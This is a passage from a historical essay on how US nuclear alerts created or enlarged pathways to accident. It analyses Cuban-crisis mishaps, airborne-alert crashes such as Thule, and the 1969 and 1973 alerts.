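The Soviet Union and the United States used sensors to watch each other's forces and, by the 1980s, each other's warning systems. Bracken concluded that the two forces had in some respects become one. He feared a mutually reinforcing alert, which a false alarm could start. In a scenario from an essay published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, one side raises its readiness while it checks the alarm, the other takes precautions in response, and those precautions seem to confirm the alarm.

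NORAD had a formal rule under which this could happen. According to Blair's account, which Barrett quotes in an appendix published by *Science & Global Security*, positive indications from any two of three sources were enough to judge with high confidence that an attack was under way. One source was strategic warning, which covers signs of rising danger rather than detected missiles, so a tense crisis and one false alarm from a sensor could have satisfied the rule. If those signs were Soviet preparations in response to an American alert, the alert itself would have helped satisfy the rule.

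In April 1978 the two sides did react to each other's movements. Two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the US east coast, where their missiles could have hit Washington and several bomber bases with almost no warning. US commanders wanted the Soviets to know that the Navy had tracked the submarines, so they raised the alert level at several SAC bases and then dispersed bombers to other airfields. During a crisis, this could have looked like preparation for an attack. The submarines soon returned to their usual positions further out.

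The evidence for this episode is largely Bracken's account, and he writes only that Soviet satellites or other sensors "apparently" detected the dispersal. The episode ended well because each side's move calmed the other. Bracken thinks this happened because nothing else was going on at the time. The Soviets could see that American bombers were moving while the submarines stayed in port, which made a general attack unlikely. If the whole US force had been on alert, they would have lost this reassurance.

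It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union reacted to the false alarms themselves. Its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter in November 1979 of a "tremendous danger", but he wrote after the American press had reported the story, and Soviet intelligence may not have noticed the alert when it happened. When reporters asked in 1980 whether another false alert could start a chain reaction, a US defence official could not promise that it wouldn't, but hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

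Bracken had no information on false alarms in the Soviet Union, and later research suggests that at least one part of its forces was less tightly coupled than his picture of a single system implies. Podvig (2025) finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard, so there was no Soviet counterpart to SAC's airborne alert for American sensors to misread. But statements Barrett collected about Soviet and Russian procedure suggest that the forces would probably move from regular duty to a combat mode in a crisis. A satellite signal might then matter less in activating the system that carries leaders' orders. If so, one of the usual checks on a decision would weaken on the Russian side as well.

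### Vague orders

The people who carry out an alert order have their own plans, equipment and ambitions. In 1973 the officials who ordered a worldwide alert thought they could signal Moscow without the public finding out. Steinbruner thought this showed how little they knew about what they were ordering, because nobody can put US forces on alert unnoticed.

Sagan thought that organizational interests explained much of the gap between such orders and what forces did. His main example outside the Cuban crisis is the secret alert that President Nixon ordered in October 1969 to alarm the Soviet Union and North Vietnam. Some commanders resisted or ignored Nixon's orders, or carried them out only in part. They carried out other orders more vigorously than they needed to, in ways that suited their own organizations. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (Sagan and Suri, 2003) describes the alert as "loosely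 coupled" to the President's orders and judges it ineffective as well as dangerous.

The forces Bracken describes are tightly coupled to warnings and to the other side's forces, but the president controls them only loosely. A president may order a mild alert and get a few provocative actions that nobody in Washington chose, and the adversary will see those actions but not the president's intention. Odom, later a general, gave a less cynical reason for this gap between orders and actions. According to The New York Review of Books, he told a Harvard seminar in 1980 that in a crisis "you tend to do the things you are organized to do". A commander with no selfish aim may still carry out an existing plan because it is the only one his staff has rehearsed.

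### Adding up the risk

Under alert, the chance of a given kind of accident changes from $p_1+\dots+p_n$, the sum of its peacetime pathways, to

$$R_{\text{alert}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i\,p_i+\sum_{j=n+1}^{m}p_j .$$

Here $k_i$ is the factor by which the alert multiplies the risk from a pathway that already existed. In the toy example it was 12,500. It can also be less than 1, as when canceling ordinary training flights prevents crashes. The strong version of the claim is that the second sum, which covers the pathways the alert creates, is not zero.

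Haste and the loss of checks that sometimes failed anyway mostly raise the multipliers. Improvised arrangements, new contacts between units, and the adversary's response can add terms to the second sum. The removal test is easy to apply to the adversary's response, because an adversary cannot react to an alert that never happened.

The second sum can matter even when an alert makes every familiar accident less likely. Suppose ten peacetime pathways each have a chance of 1 in a million per day, for a total of 1 in 100,000. An alert halves all of them and adds one new pathway with a chance of 1 in 100,000. The total is now 1.5 in 100,000, 50 percent higher than before. A commander who looked only at the familiar pathways would think the alert had halved the risk.

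### Can extra attention make up for it?

One objection is that people are more careful when the stakes are high. An alert fills the command posts, brings in senior officers and makes everyone concentrate. Official reviews of the Cuban crisis were full of praise. The Defense Department's assessment, quoted by Toton and Scouras, found an "exemplary degree of professional competence and skill". Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the electronic system's errors in June 1980, and that the United States had been in no way close to nuclear war.

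In the toy example, with one safeguard gone, each of the remaining three would have to fail only about 1 time in 464 to restore the original protection. People would have to be more than four and a half times as reliable as in peacetime, which is a lot to ask of a crew that has hardly slept. Once haste had set in, adding a supervisor who caught nine errors out of ten would not be enough, because the chance of an error getting through would fall only from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 80,000. But if the alert left all four safeguards in place and closer attention halved the failure rate of each, errors would get through one-sixteenth as often as in peacetime.

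Extra attention can therefore outweigh the other effects when an alert is short, keeps the usual checks and involves familiar work. A base that doubles its guards for two days and moves no weapons may well be safer than usual. Extra attention is least likely to be enough in a long alert, when tired people do unfamiliar jobs with armed weapons.

Supervisors also tend to look where they expect trouble, so they do less to block accident routes that nobody has foreseen, though they can still block some. In June 1980 the officers had no checklist for a chip that turned zeros into twos. They rejected the data because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, used similar judgement when a new satellite system reported a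 handful of American missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, he reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles.

Both judgements depended partly on what the officers expected an attack to look like, and a crisis changes those expectations. RAND researchers note that leaders may be more inclined to launch on apparently credible signs of attack when tension is high. Sagan similarly argued that the American alarms might have gone worse if relations with Moscow had been more tense or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, a Soviet submarine exercise launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the track of one looked unusual enough for US officers to call a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that day, the direct lines from the sensors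 would have shown real missiles.

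## Which mishaps of October 1962 needed the alert to happen?

According to the National Security Archive (2008), historians long treated the Cuban missile crisis as a lesson in how leaders manage danger. Sagan studied the squadrons, missile crews and radar operators who carried out the alert. He searched the archives for near-accidents, since none of the mishaps had ended in a nuclear explosion or a war. In a conference abstract with almost the same title as his book, *Limits of safety*, he reported finding several that were previously unknown.

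Nuclear weapons were a hard test for Perrow's theory. Their safety record looked excellent, and the armed forces had strong reasons to keep it that way, so signs of serious trouble there would be stronger evidence for it than signs of trouble in a badly run factory. But Sagan was searching for failures, so his cases leave out all the bases where nothing happened. They can show that a kind of accident was possible, but not how often alerts go wrong.

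Units often wrote the records of their own mistakes, so the records have gaps too. Burr points out that SAC's secret history of the crisis omits the American U-2 that strayed over Siberia. The pilot's unit recorded the flight as "100 per cent successful". McMullen, Volan and colleagues wrote more frankly about the fighter squadrons in *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, though they wrote soon after the crisis and did not try to assess it.

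Most readers know these incidents from popular lists of close calls. One of the fuller lists is *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* by the physician Alan Phillips. He followed Sagan wherever his sources disagreed, but official histories contradict some of his details. The accounts below of the Vandenberg launch, the Moorestown radar and the bomber route rely mainly on his summaries, so their details are less certain.

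### The lost U-2 and the nuclear-armed fighters

At midnight Alaska time, at the start of 27 October, Captain Charles Maultsby took off in a U-2 to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. Dobbs (2008), a journalist who reconstructed the flight from Maultsby's journals and two official charts, reports that the northern lights kept Maultsby from fixing his position by the stars, and his compass was useless so near the pole. He strayed over the Chukotka Peninsula in north-eastern Siberia, more than a thousand miles off course. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, but they could climb only to about 10,000 feet below him.

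All of this could have happened in peacetime. The Air Force flew these missions routinely, and nobody had thought to suspend them during the crisis. Phillips mentions another U-2 that strayed into Soviet airspace in August.

At SAC's request, the Alaskan Air Command sent two F-102 fighters from Galena, in western Alaska, to protect the U-2. Because of the alert, they carried nuclear missiles instead of conventional weapons. Technicians at Galena had made the swap earlier that week, which was standard procedure when the squadron went on heightened alert. ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war* gives the level as DEFCON 3. Only the President could authorize the use of these missiles, but each pilot was alone in his cockpit and could fire one by pushing a few buttons. One of the pilots, Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, was recently out of flight school. He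 wondered what he would do if he met the Soviet fighters, because he had no other weapon to defend himself with.

The missing safeguard was therefore the conventional missile, which a frightened pilot could have fired without using a nuclear weapon. Nobody else on board could have stopped him. As it turned out, the Soviet and American fighters did not fight. One group of Soviet fighters had already turned away to look for fuel. Maultsby shut down his engine with 12 minutes of fuel left and glided towards Alaska, where the F-102s found him. (Phillips has him run out of fuel over Siberia. The National Security Archive puts this at the moment he left Soviet airspace, and Dobbs places the shutdown over the Bering Strait.)

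Senior officers did little to reduce the danger. SAC could follow the U-2 and the Soviet fighters by listening to Soviet air defence radio, but its officers didn't tell Maultsby where he was, because that might have revealed that they were listening. They told the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, at 1:41 p.m. Washington time, more than an hour and a half after the U-2 had entered Soviet airspace. By then another U-2 had left for the North Pole on the same route, and McNamara had it recalled.

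Without the alert, the F-102s would have carried conventional weapons. In December 1959 the Joint Chiefs had also allowed fighters in Alaska to fly with nuclear rockets only under increased readiness. The alert therefore created a new pathway to a nuclear shot at a Soviet fighter, and this is the firmest of the six judgements. Dobbs writes that using such a weapon was "virtually unthinkable", so the shot may still have been very unlikely.

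Moscow could also have mistaken the U-2 for a bomber. Khrushchev raised this danger with Kennedy the next day, and wrote that the flight had happened "when everything has been put into combat readiness". Soviet officers could have made that mistake in a crisis without any American alert, so this part of the incident is an old pathway to accident that the alert made more likely.

### Unfinished missiles in Montana

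The alert clearly also caused the rush to arm the first Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom, but it is harder to establish what accident the rush made possible. Contractors handed over the first group of ten missiles to SAC on 24 October, according to *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (2016). SAC went to DEFCON 2 the same day. *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022) reports that the wing accepted the missiles before Boeing's technicians had finished their tests, and that nobody was entirely sure they would work. General Power ordered the wing commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them, and Andrus's airmen had to improvise, or "kluge the system".

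The first missile probably went on alert on 27 October. Hallsell, the wing's historian, records that this happened at 3:07 p.m. at a silo near Neihart, and Norris gives the same date. Phillips and an Air Force Global Strike Command page give 26 October, but Hallsell's entry is the most specific.

More alarmingly, Phillips writes that no armed guards were available to bring the launch equipment and codes from their usual separate storage, so the staff put everything in the silo, and one person could then have launched an armed missile. This is hard to reconcile with the system's design. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021) describes a launch crew of two officers in an underground control centre, between 3.5 and 17.5 miles from the silos. Phillips may have meant the control centre rather than the silo. Hallsell's later article confirms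 that the airmen improvised, but doesn't describe what they did or mention any breach of the two-person rule.

According to the Global Strike Command, crews began installing the first missile early on 21 October, the day before Kennedy's speech, so it would soon have been in its silo even without an alert. But the alert removed the usual wait for tests to finish, so crews were still testing and repairing the missiles after putting them on alert. Phillips reports that they repeatedly took missiles off alert when they found faults.

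A fault in an untested launch system could therefore have affected an armed missile, which would not have happened under peacetime rules. The alert at Malmstrom thus created a new route to accident. The evidence that the handover was hurried is strong, but there is little evidence that an unauthorized launch was ever close, and Phillips writes that no combination of errors threatened one. The remaining protection was that crews needed a valid order to launch and found the faults before they mattered.

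### The test launch at Vandenberg

At 4 a.m. on 26 October, a crew at Vandenberg in California launched a missile on a test scheduled before the crisis. Phillips identifies it as a Titan and writes that the launch went ahead without further orders from Washington. By Norris's count, fewer than half of the base's launchers held armed missiles even four days after the test, so Phillips exaggerates when he writes that all the other intercontinental missiles there had received nuclear warheads when the forces went to DEFCON 3.

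Phillips worries that Soviet observers knew about the warheads but didn't know this launch was a test, and might have taken it for the first shot of a war. He assumes they were watching the base as closely as the Americans watched Cuba, but gives no evidence that they noticed either the warheads or the launch.

Armies also test missiles in peacetime, and the other side can misread those tests, as American officers briefly did with the Soviet submarine exercise of March 1980. In October 1962 Soviet officers might have feared any missile launched from California, even if every warhead had stayed in storage. The launch looked worse only to someone who knew that the other missiles had been armed. On this reading, the alert enlarged an existing pathway to accident. The missing safeguard was a review of scheduled tests by someone who knew about the alert. There is no sign that the accident began,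 so nothing in particular stopped it.

If a crew had instead mistaken an armed missile for the test missile and fired it, the accident would have depended on the alert, which had put warheads on the test range. Even this route to accident would not be new if SAC had kept some armed missiles at Vandenberg in ordinary times. Phillips doesn't suggest that anyone came close to such a mistake, so it is a poor basis for classifying the incident.

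The two kinds of work did interfere with each other elsewhere. That afternoon, a test missile from Florida worried radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, until they plotted its course. Only then did the military order that warning radar operators be told about test launches in advance.

### The bear at Duluth

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence control centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it, and the sabotage alarm went out to other bases. Investigators later decided that the intruder was "a large animal — probably a bear", in the words of McMullen and colleagues. Later accounts identify it as a bear with more certainty, and NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII* gives its species.

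Accounts differ on where the dangerous part happened. Phillips, following Sagan, places it at Volk Field in Wisconsin, where an incorrectly wired alarm sounded the klaxon that ordered fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills at DEFCON 3, so they believed war had begun. Their nuclear-armed F-106s were starting down the runway when a car from the command centre signalled them to stop. Racket's *The Duluth Minnesota Bear That Could've Started Nuclear War*, which includes an interview with Sagan, also places the wiring mistake at Volk.

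McMullen and colleagues say the false start happened at Duluth itself. The 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron could not identify the klaxon signal and ordered its alert aircraft to take off. Officers cleared up the confusion and recalled the F-106s before any left the ground. The Air Force then changed the klaxon system at Duluth.

Both accounts may be true. The squadron was based at Duluth but had moved some of its F-106s to Volk on 23 October, so it had aircraft at both places. The official historians also mention Duluth only as an example of the alarm's effects. But there may have been only one event, which someone attributed to the wrong base.

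The location matters because the removal test gives a different answer for each base. At Duluth, a third of the squadron's fighters had stood on 15-minute alert since January 1962, and the official history indicates that such aircraft were armed. A confusing klaxon could therefore have launched them in any month of that year. The October alert did not create this pathway, but it made a mistaken launch more likely because there were more armed aircraft and the pilots could no longer assume that an alarm was a drill.

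Volk was an Air National Guard field that was fully operational only in summer. Under the peacetime plan, fighters would stop there for a few hours to refuel and restart. Nuclear storage was planned for a later phase of construction. The nuclear-armed fighters were there because of the dispersal on 22 October, so a false take-off from Volk needed the alert to happen.

Volk also lacked some of the usual ways to correct a mistake. The control centres generally had only one ordinary telephone line to each dispersal base, and the Air Force was still looking for enough tower operators to staff these bases around the clock. These shortages would explain why someone had to use a car. In *The Missiles of 1962*, Katzenstein (2025) credits base commanders and submarine captains with stopping several malfunctions from escalating during the crisis.

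If the fighters had taken off, they might have met American bombers. SAC had dispersed its B-47s to airfields in the same region without warning the air defence units, and eight of the bombers had arrived at Duluth. The region's controllers lacked some of the information on SAC's routes that they needed to let its bombers through safely. Pilots who thought war had begun would have depended on those controllers to tell them which aircraft were hostile.

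The classification of Volk as a new pathway is therefore tentative. The dispersal is a firmer example, although a much smaller event. On the afternoon of 22 October, crews loaded all available interceptors in the region with their main weapons, and a third of the aircraft then left for other airfields. An F-106 from Selfridge in Michigan ran into the runway barrier at Hulman Field, Indiana. The runway was short and in poor condition, there was a strong crosswind, and the aircraft's braking parachute failed.

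The damage was minor. McMullen and colleagues don't state whether this F-106 carried a nuclear rocket, but it probably did, given the order to load. In November, fighters carried nuclear weapons between the dispersal bases and their home bases every day, on routes that avoided densely populated areas. Air Force safety inspectors who visited that month found no faults in how crews handled the weapons.

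### The Moorestown radar

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, operators at Moorestown reported to NORAD that a missile was on its way from Cuba. They had turned their radar towards the island to watch for launches. According to Phillips, they expected the missile to land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. A satellite had come over the horizon while they were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba, and they confused the two. NORAD alerted its whole command. After 9:02 passed without an explosion, the operators explained their mistake.

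NORAD could not quickly disprove the warning and had to wait to learn that it was false, because two checks were missing. Other radars should have covered the same area and could have shown that the report was wrong, but they were not working. The unit that normally told Moorestown when satellites would pass had been given other work because of the crisis.

The same thing nearly happened again that afternoon. At 5:26 p.m. a radar that had just begun operating at Laredo, Texas, reported a satellite as two possible missiles over Georgia. NORAD's staff trusted the report more because they thought it came from Moorestown. They largely dismissed it once no impact followed.

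The Moorestown false alarm counts as a new pathway because it depended on the alert. Without the emergency watch on Cuba, the radar would not have been looking for missiles from the south or running a tape that simulated one. Giving the radar a job it did not have in peacetime is comparable to putting a weapon where peacetime rules would not allow it. Operators can also mistake a simulated attack for a real one in peacetime, as the false alarm of November 1979 showed. That similarity is too general to make Moorestown an old pathway, because it leaves out what the radar was doing.

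Moorestown therefore tentatively passes the test as a new pathway. Leaders might have ordered a watch on Cuba without raising the readiness of any nuclear force. If so, the crisis was responsible rather than the alert. The details of the incident also come only from Phillips's summary.

### The northern bomber route

SAC had learned in August that one of its airborne alert routes was unsafe. The route ran from the northern tip of Ellesmere Island in Canada across the Arctic Ocean to Barter Island, off the north coast of Alaska. On 23 August 1962 the crew of a nuclear-armed B-52 flew on a heading 20 degrees too far north. The bomber came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island, where American officers believed there were fighters with a range of 400 miles.

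Navigators had few ways to check their position in that region, and SAC decided to use a less provocative route. According to Phillips, SAC had not issued the orders when the crisis began, so bombers flew the old route day and night throughout it.

The August error happened at everyday readiness, so the pathway clearly existed before the alert, which only put more bombers on it. SAC's airborne alert grew to about six times its normal size. If each flight had the same chance of a serious navigation error, and the northern route kept its share of the flights, the expected number of errors also rose about sixfold. Six is therefore a rough estimate of the multiplier $k_i$ for this pathway, though crews may have navigated more carefully during the crisis, which would lower it. The new route was the safeguard that had been missing, and Phillips reports no repeat of the error in October.

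An error would also have had worse consequences. Maultsby lost his way in the same part of the Arctic on 27 October, and Soviet fighters from bases in that region chased him. A B-52 that repeated the August mistake that day could have met the same air defences while they were already looking for an intruder, and it would have been carrying hydrogen bombs.

### How the six cases divide

Four of the six incidents are new pathways, and two are old pathways that the alert enlarged. All six are related to the alert, as expected, since the cases come from research on alerts. Phillips's list does include an unrelated event. A Soviet satellite broke up in orbit on 24 October, and the astronomer Bernard Lovell later wrote that the United States had mistaken the breakup for a massive missile attack. The American alert did not cause the breakup, and a nervous observer could have misread it even if readiness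 had not changed.

| Incident | What the alert contributed | Class | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters sent up for the U-2 | Nuclear missiles in place of conventional ones | New pathway | Firm. Dobbs ties the change of weapons to the alert |
| Minutemen at Malmstrom | Armed missiles on alert before the tests were complete | New pathway | Firm on the hurried handover, weak on how close a launch was |
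| False take-off order at Volk Field | Nuclear-armed fighters at a base that normally had none | New pathway | Tentative. McMullen and colleagues place the false start at Duluth, where it would be an enlarged old pathway |
| False launch report from Moorestown | A radar doing an unfamiliar job, with fewer checks | New pathway | Tentative. The watch on Cuba may belong to the crisis rather than the alert |
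| Test launch at Vandenberg | Armed missiles near the test launcher | Enlarged old pathway | Tentative. There is no evidence of how Soviet observers reacted |
| Northern bomber route | About six times as many airborne alert flights | Enlarged old pathway | Firm. The error had already happened in August |
| No case among the six | Nothing | Unrelated to the alert | Not applicable |

If the three tentative judgements changed, there could be as few as two new pathways or as many as five. One is enough to support the strong version of the claim, and the case of the fighters in Alaska is one. Nobody can say how likely Schmutz was to fire, so this case does not show how much risk was added.

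## Do other alerts show the same pattern?

SAC went to DEFCON 2 only once, so the mishaps of October 1962 could be unique to that crisis, and there are few other alerts to compare it with. Smithsonian magazine counts four worldwide rises in the DEFCON, in May 1960, October 1962, October 1973 and September 2001, and at least a dozen smaller alerts that covered one region or command. The four do not include President Nixon's secret alert of 1969. Other evidence comes from the bombers that SAC kept in the air every day during the 1960s and from an episode in 1983 when an American general decided against an alert.

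### May 1960: the first worldwide DEFCON 3

Officials in Washington ordered this alert because they worried that the Soviet Union might move against the United States or its European allies after the Paris summit collapsed. It was very brief, and Burr and Kimball mention no accident.

High reliability theory would predict that nothing went wrong in a short alert like the one in 1960. But Sagan found many of the mishaps of 1962 by searching the records of the units involved. Without a similar search for 1960, the lack of reported accidents is weak evidence that there were none.

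### Airborne alert: an alert that SAC made permanent

For much of the 1960s, SAC kept B-52s with hydrogen bombs in the air every day, whatever the DEFCON level. Some allies disliked such flights from the start. State Department memos from 1959, which the National Security Archive published, describe Canadian officials as increasingly anxious that nuclear-armed SAC flights over their country might trigger a war.

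Three crashes became well known:

- On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell. One came down by parachute and went through several of the steps that would arm it.
- On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs blew up and scattered plutonium. Another bomb sank in the Mediterranean, and the search for it took almost three months.
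- On 21 January 1968 a B-52 with four bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland.

None of these three accidents passes the removal test if the baseline is SAC's everyday readiness, because the flights were part of it. But all three pass when compared with a force that keeps its bombs in storage on the ground, because the airborne alert made it possible for a bomb to fall out of an aircraft.

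The crashes also allow a rough estimate of how dangerous the flights were. In 1962 SAC normally launched 12 a day. At that pace it would have flown about 30,600 in the seven years between Goldsboro and Thule, or roughly 10,000 for each of the three crashes. The larger airborne alert during the Cuban crisis involved 2,088 flights, so the expected number of crashes was

$$2{,}088\times\frac{3}{30{,}600}\approx 0.2.$$

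At this rate, SAC had about a four in five chance of getting through the crisis without a crash even if the flights were no safer than usual, so its clean record that month is weak evidence that crews had made them safer. The true crash rate was probably higher, because other armed bombers crashed in those years and SAC later reduced the number of flights.

### How a crash at Thule could have imitated an attack

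Thule also had a radar station for detecting Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. A Soviet attack might well have begun by destroying it, so if officers in the United States suddenly lost contact with the station, they had to decide whether a communications line had broken or a war had begun.

On the night of 24 November 1961, every line between SAC's headquarters and NORAD failed, and SAC also lost contact with the warning radars. The supposedly independent lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. SAC alerted its bases, and B-52 crews started their engines. According to Phillips, officers then reached an airborne B-52 near Thule by radio, and its crew confirmed with the radar stations that there had been no attack.

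Phillips also cites a reader, a former technician at Plattsburgh Air Force Base, who remembered the order arriving there as the highest level of alert, under which bombers were to fly straight to their targets without waiting for a second message. A correction came before any took off. This is one man's memory, and Phillips gives no document to support it.

So the bomber near Thule had already proved useful as a check. By 1968 NORAD had three ways to find out whether the station had survived. It could call the station directly by radio, relay a call through the B-52, or check the "bomb alarm", a set of sensors near important sites. These sent a red signal at the flash of a nuclear explosion, before the blast could destroy the sensors. A yellow signal meant only that a sensor had failed or lost contact.

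Sagan realized that a single accident could affect all three. Phillips summarizes the sequence below. The first two steps happened, and the others would have followed if a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion.

1. A fire broke out on the B-52. The pilot prepared to land at Thule, but the fire spread so quickly that the crew had to bail out before they could contact SAC's headquarters.
2. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed seven miles offshore. Its fuel and the conventional explosives in its bombs blew up.
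3. A nuclear explosion at that distance, or closer to the base, would have cut off the direct radio link.
4. The flash would have turned the bomb alarm red.
5. The bomber could no longer relay a call because it had been destroyed in the crash.
6. Officers in the United States would have had three signs that a nuclear weapon had hit Thule and the bomber, and no sign of an accident.

Officers at SAC might have remembered that their own bomber was carrying hydrogen bombs near the base. The White House might not have known this, because the route map the President had approved showed no flight near Thule. SAC had apparently changed the route without telling the White House.

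The third step is the least likely. Engineers call a bomb "one-point safe" if its conventional explosives can go off at a single point without causing a nuclear explosion. Phillips writes that nobody could guarantee that the bombs of the time were one-point safe. However, the explosives did go off at both Palomares and Thule, and neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. A bomb alarm could also turn red by mistake. During the power failure in the north-eastern United States in November 1965, alarms in two cities showed red because of faulty circuits, and the civilian Office of Emergency Planning put its command centre on full alert. An ordinary crash into the base might therefore have looked like an attack, but only if the alarm had failed at the same moment.

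The aircraft that was supposed to show whether Thule had been attacked also carried bombs that could have destroyed the base. This is a good example of Perrow's argument that safety measures can create new kinds of accident. An unarmed aircraft could have done the same job without that danger.

### October 1969: Nixon's secret readiness test

After the crash at Thule, SAC stopped routinely flying bombers with nuclear weapons aboard, but it kept plans to do so in a crisis. SAC's annual history (Strategic Air Command, 1974) listed nine waiting areas for bombers on airborne alert, including a polar one that tankers from Thule would support.

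SAC flew armed bombers again in October 1969. Early that month Nixon secretly told the Pentagon to raise the readiness of the nuclear forces. The Pentagon called this the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test. Burr and Kimball report that SAC put its bombers on higher alert. The Navy raised its readiness too, sent aircraft carriers and other ships on unusual manoeuvres, and followed Soviet merchant ships bound for North Vietnam. Near the end of the alert, they write, nuclear-armed bombers flew over northern Alaska for 18 hours at a time.

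They mention no crash. But if one of these bombers had crashed with its weapons, the accident would have passed the removal test even against SAC's everyday readiness, because by 1969 SAC's bombs normally stayed on the ground. The 1969 flights therefore created a new risk, whereas the expanded airborne alert of 1962 had only multiplied an existing one.

Burr and Kimball think that Nixon wanted to worry the Soviet Union enough to make it press North Vietnam for concessions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that the State Department's historians, who had access to the full classified record, found no definitive explanation for the alert. They gave Vietnam as one possibility and deterring a Soviet attack on China as the other. The Soviet Union and China were in a violent border dispute, and US intelligence reports from the time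 indicated that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on China's nuclear facilities. In his memoirs, Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that the United States had "raised our profile somewhat" over those threats, which may refer to the alert.

General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the military's most senior officer, did not know the purpose either. On 6 November he complained to the Secretary of Defense that the operation's success was hard to measure because "the objectives of the test are unknown". He suggested that in future the two of them and the senior commanders should at least know the goals.

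In *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, Sagan and Suri found a gap between Nixon's orders and what commanders did. Wheeler's complaint suggests a reason for it other than self-interest. Commanders who don't know what an alert is for cannot fit their actions to its purpose, even if they want to, so they have to rely on their own judgement and existing plans. Secrecy may therefore explain part of what looks like self-interest. It cannot explain all of it, since commanders in Europe also raised readiness on their own initiative in October 1962, when the purpose was obvious.

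The signal seems to have had little effect in Moscow. The CIA reported on 27 October that it had seen no sign of acute Soviet concern. Burr and Kimball suggest that the Soviets may have found the alert pointless or not credible, because there was no crisis between the two countries.

### October 1973: DEFCON 3 during the Arab-Israeli war

On the evening of 24 October 1973, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that if the United States would not help enforce a ceasefire between Egypt and Israel, the Soviet Union might have to act alone. The Department of Defense's official history, *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, judges that he was bluffing, but officials in Washington thought Soviet troops might land in Egypt the next morning. Nixon was asleep, and his aides thought he was too distraught to take part. A small group led by Kissinger, who was by now also secretary of state, agreed to move to DEFCON 3. Admiral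 Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, issued the order at 11:41 p.m.

Kissinger asked whether the alert could stay secret from the American public, and Moorer told him it could. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, recalled looking at Moorer "in amazement", because the air defence forces were largely reservists and their families would be getting telephone calls in the middle of the night. Kissinger learned from the radio the next morning that the news had spread worldwide. So at least one of the officials who ordered the alert went along with it even though he understood that it could not stay secret.

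#### What SAC did and what it left alone

SAC prepared a strike force of more than a thousand aircraft. It had only 463 bombers that summer, so most of the aircraft must have been tankers. The National Security Archive reports that 99.5 percent of US intercontinental missiles were on high alert. This was a smaller change than it sounds, since solid-fuel missiles had made very high readiness normal. The percentage probably excludes missiles that contractors were modernizing, which SAC counted as unavailable.

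Strategic Air Command's own record of the alert, *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973), describes several decisions that were more cautious than those of 1962. SAC had taken five missile launch sites in Wyoming out of service and was about to hand them to civilian contractors for modernization. It ordered its crews not to bring them back to alert. At Malmstrom in 1962, by contrast, SAC had rushed missiles into service before contractors finished their tests. SAC also told its units to keep sending aircraft to depots for scheduled maintenance, and it did not recall reconnaissance crews from leave.

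But SAC did begin something that resembled its 1962 takeover of test missiles. On the morning of 25 October it ordered six controllers from five bases to go to Vandenberg as soon as possible. Less than an hour later it also ordered teams that maintain the warhead-carrying sections of missiles to travel to a destination that is censored in the document. SAC may have been preparing to arm missiles at the test base again, but it cancelled both orders that evening, before any such work got far.

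#### The bombers from Guam

Kissinger's group also recalled B-52s from Guam so that Soviet intelligence would notice. The Department of Defense gives the number as 75, while SAC's chronology lists 71 B-52Gs and seven tankers. Nearly two weeks earlier, General John Meyer, SAC's commander, had recommended bringing about 100 B-52s home because of the uncertain situation in the Middle East. The alert therefore gave SAC much of what it already wanted, as Sagan would expect, although Meyer's reason was sensible.

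SAC had sent the bombers to the Pacific for the war in Southeast Asia, so their crews needed time to prepare for nuclear missions again. Its peacetime plan, described in the Strategic Air Command history, allowed for this:

| Stage | Peacetime plan | October 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| First take-off | Within 72 hours of the order | About 12 hours after the order |
| Training and certification | Six days, after six days for the move | After the aircraft were on alert, as resources allowed |
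| First bomber on alert | Day 12 | First priority on arrival |

In the peacetime plan, crews had to study their war missions and pass certification before the first bomber stood alert. In October 1973 SAC told the bases receiving the bombers to put them on alert first and complete the training later. If any crew took charge of an armed bomber without the usual preparation, it did so only because of the alert. That would be a new pathway to accident, similar to the hurried handover at Malmstrom. This conclusion is tentative because the chronology doesn't record which training the crews missed or whether anything went wrong.

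#### More generals than SAC had

The alert plans also required more generals in total than SAC had. SAC always had a general in the air who could take over if an attack killed its leaders. At DEFCON 3, its plan for replacing them called for eight more generals, five at its headquarters in Nebraska and three at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. Other alert plans needed generals too.

SAC named enough generals but let them stay at their normal posts, within reach of a telephone. This worked for those at headquarters, who were close to their aircraft, but left Ellsworth without a general. Major General Ray Sitton, SAC's deputy chief of staff for operations, concluded that this absence "would have inhibited" a launch of the bombers under positive control, as well as the launch or dispersal of airborne command posts. In this case the alert plan weakened the "always" side of the always/never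 problem.

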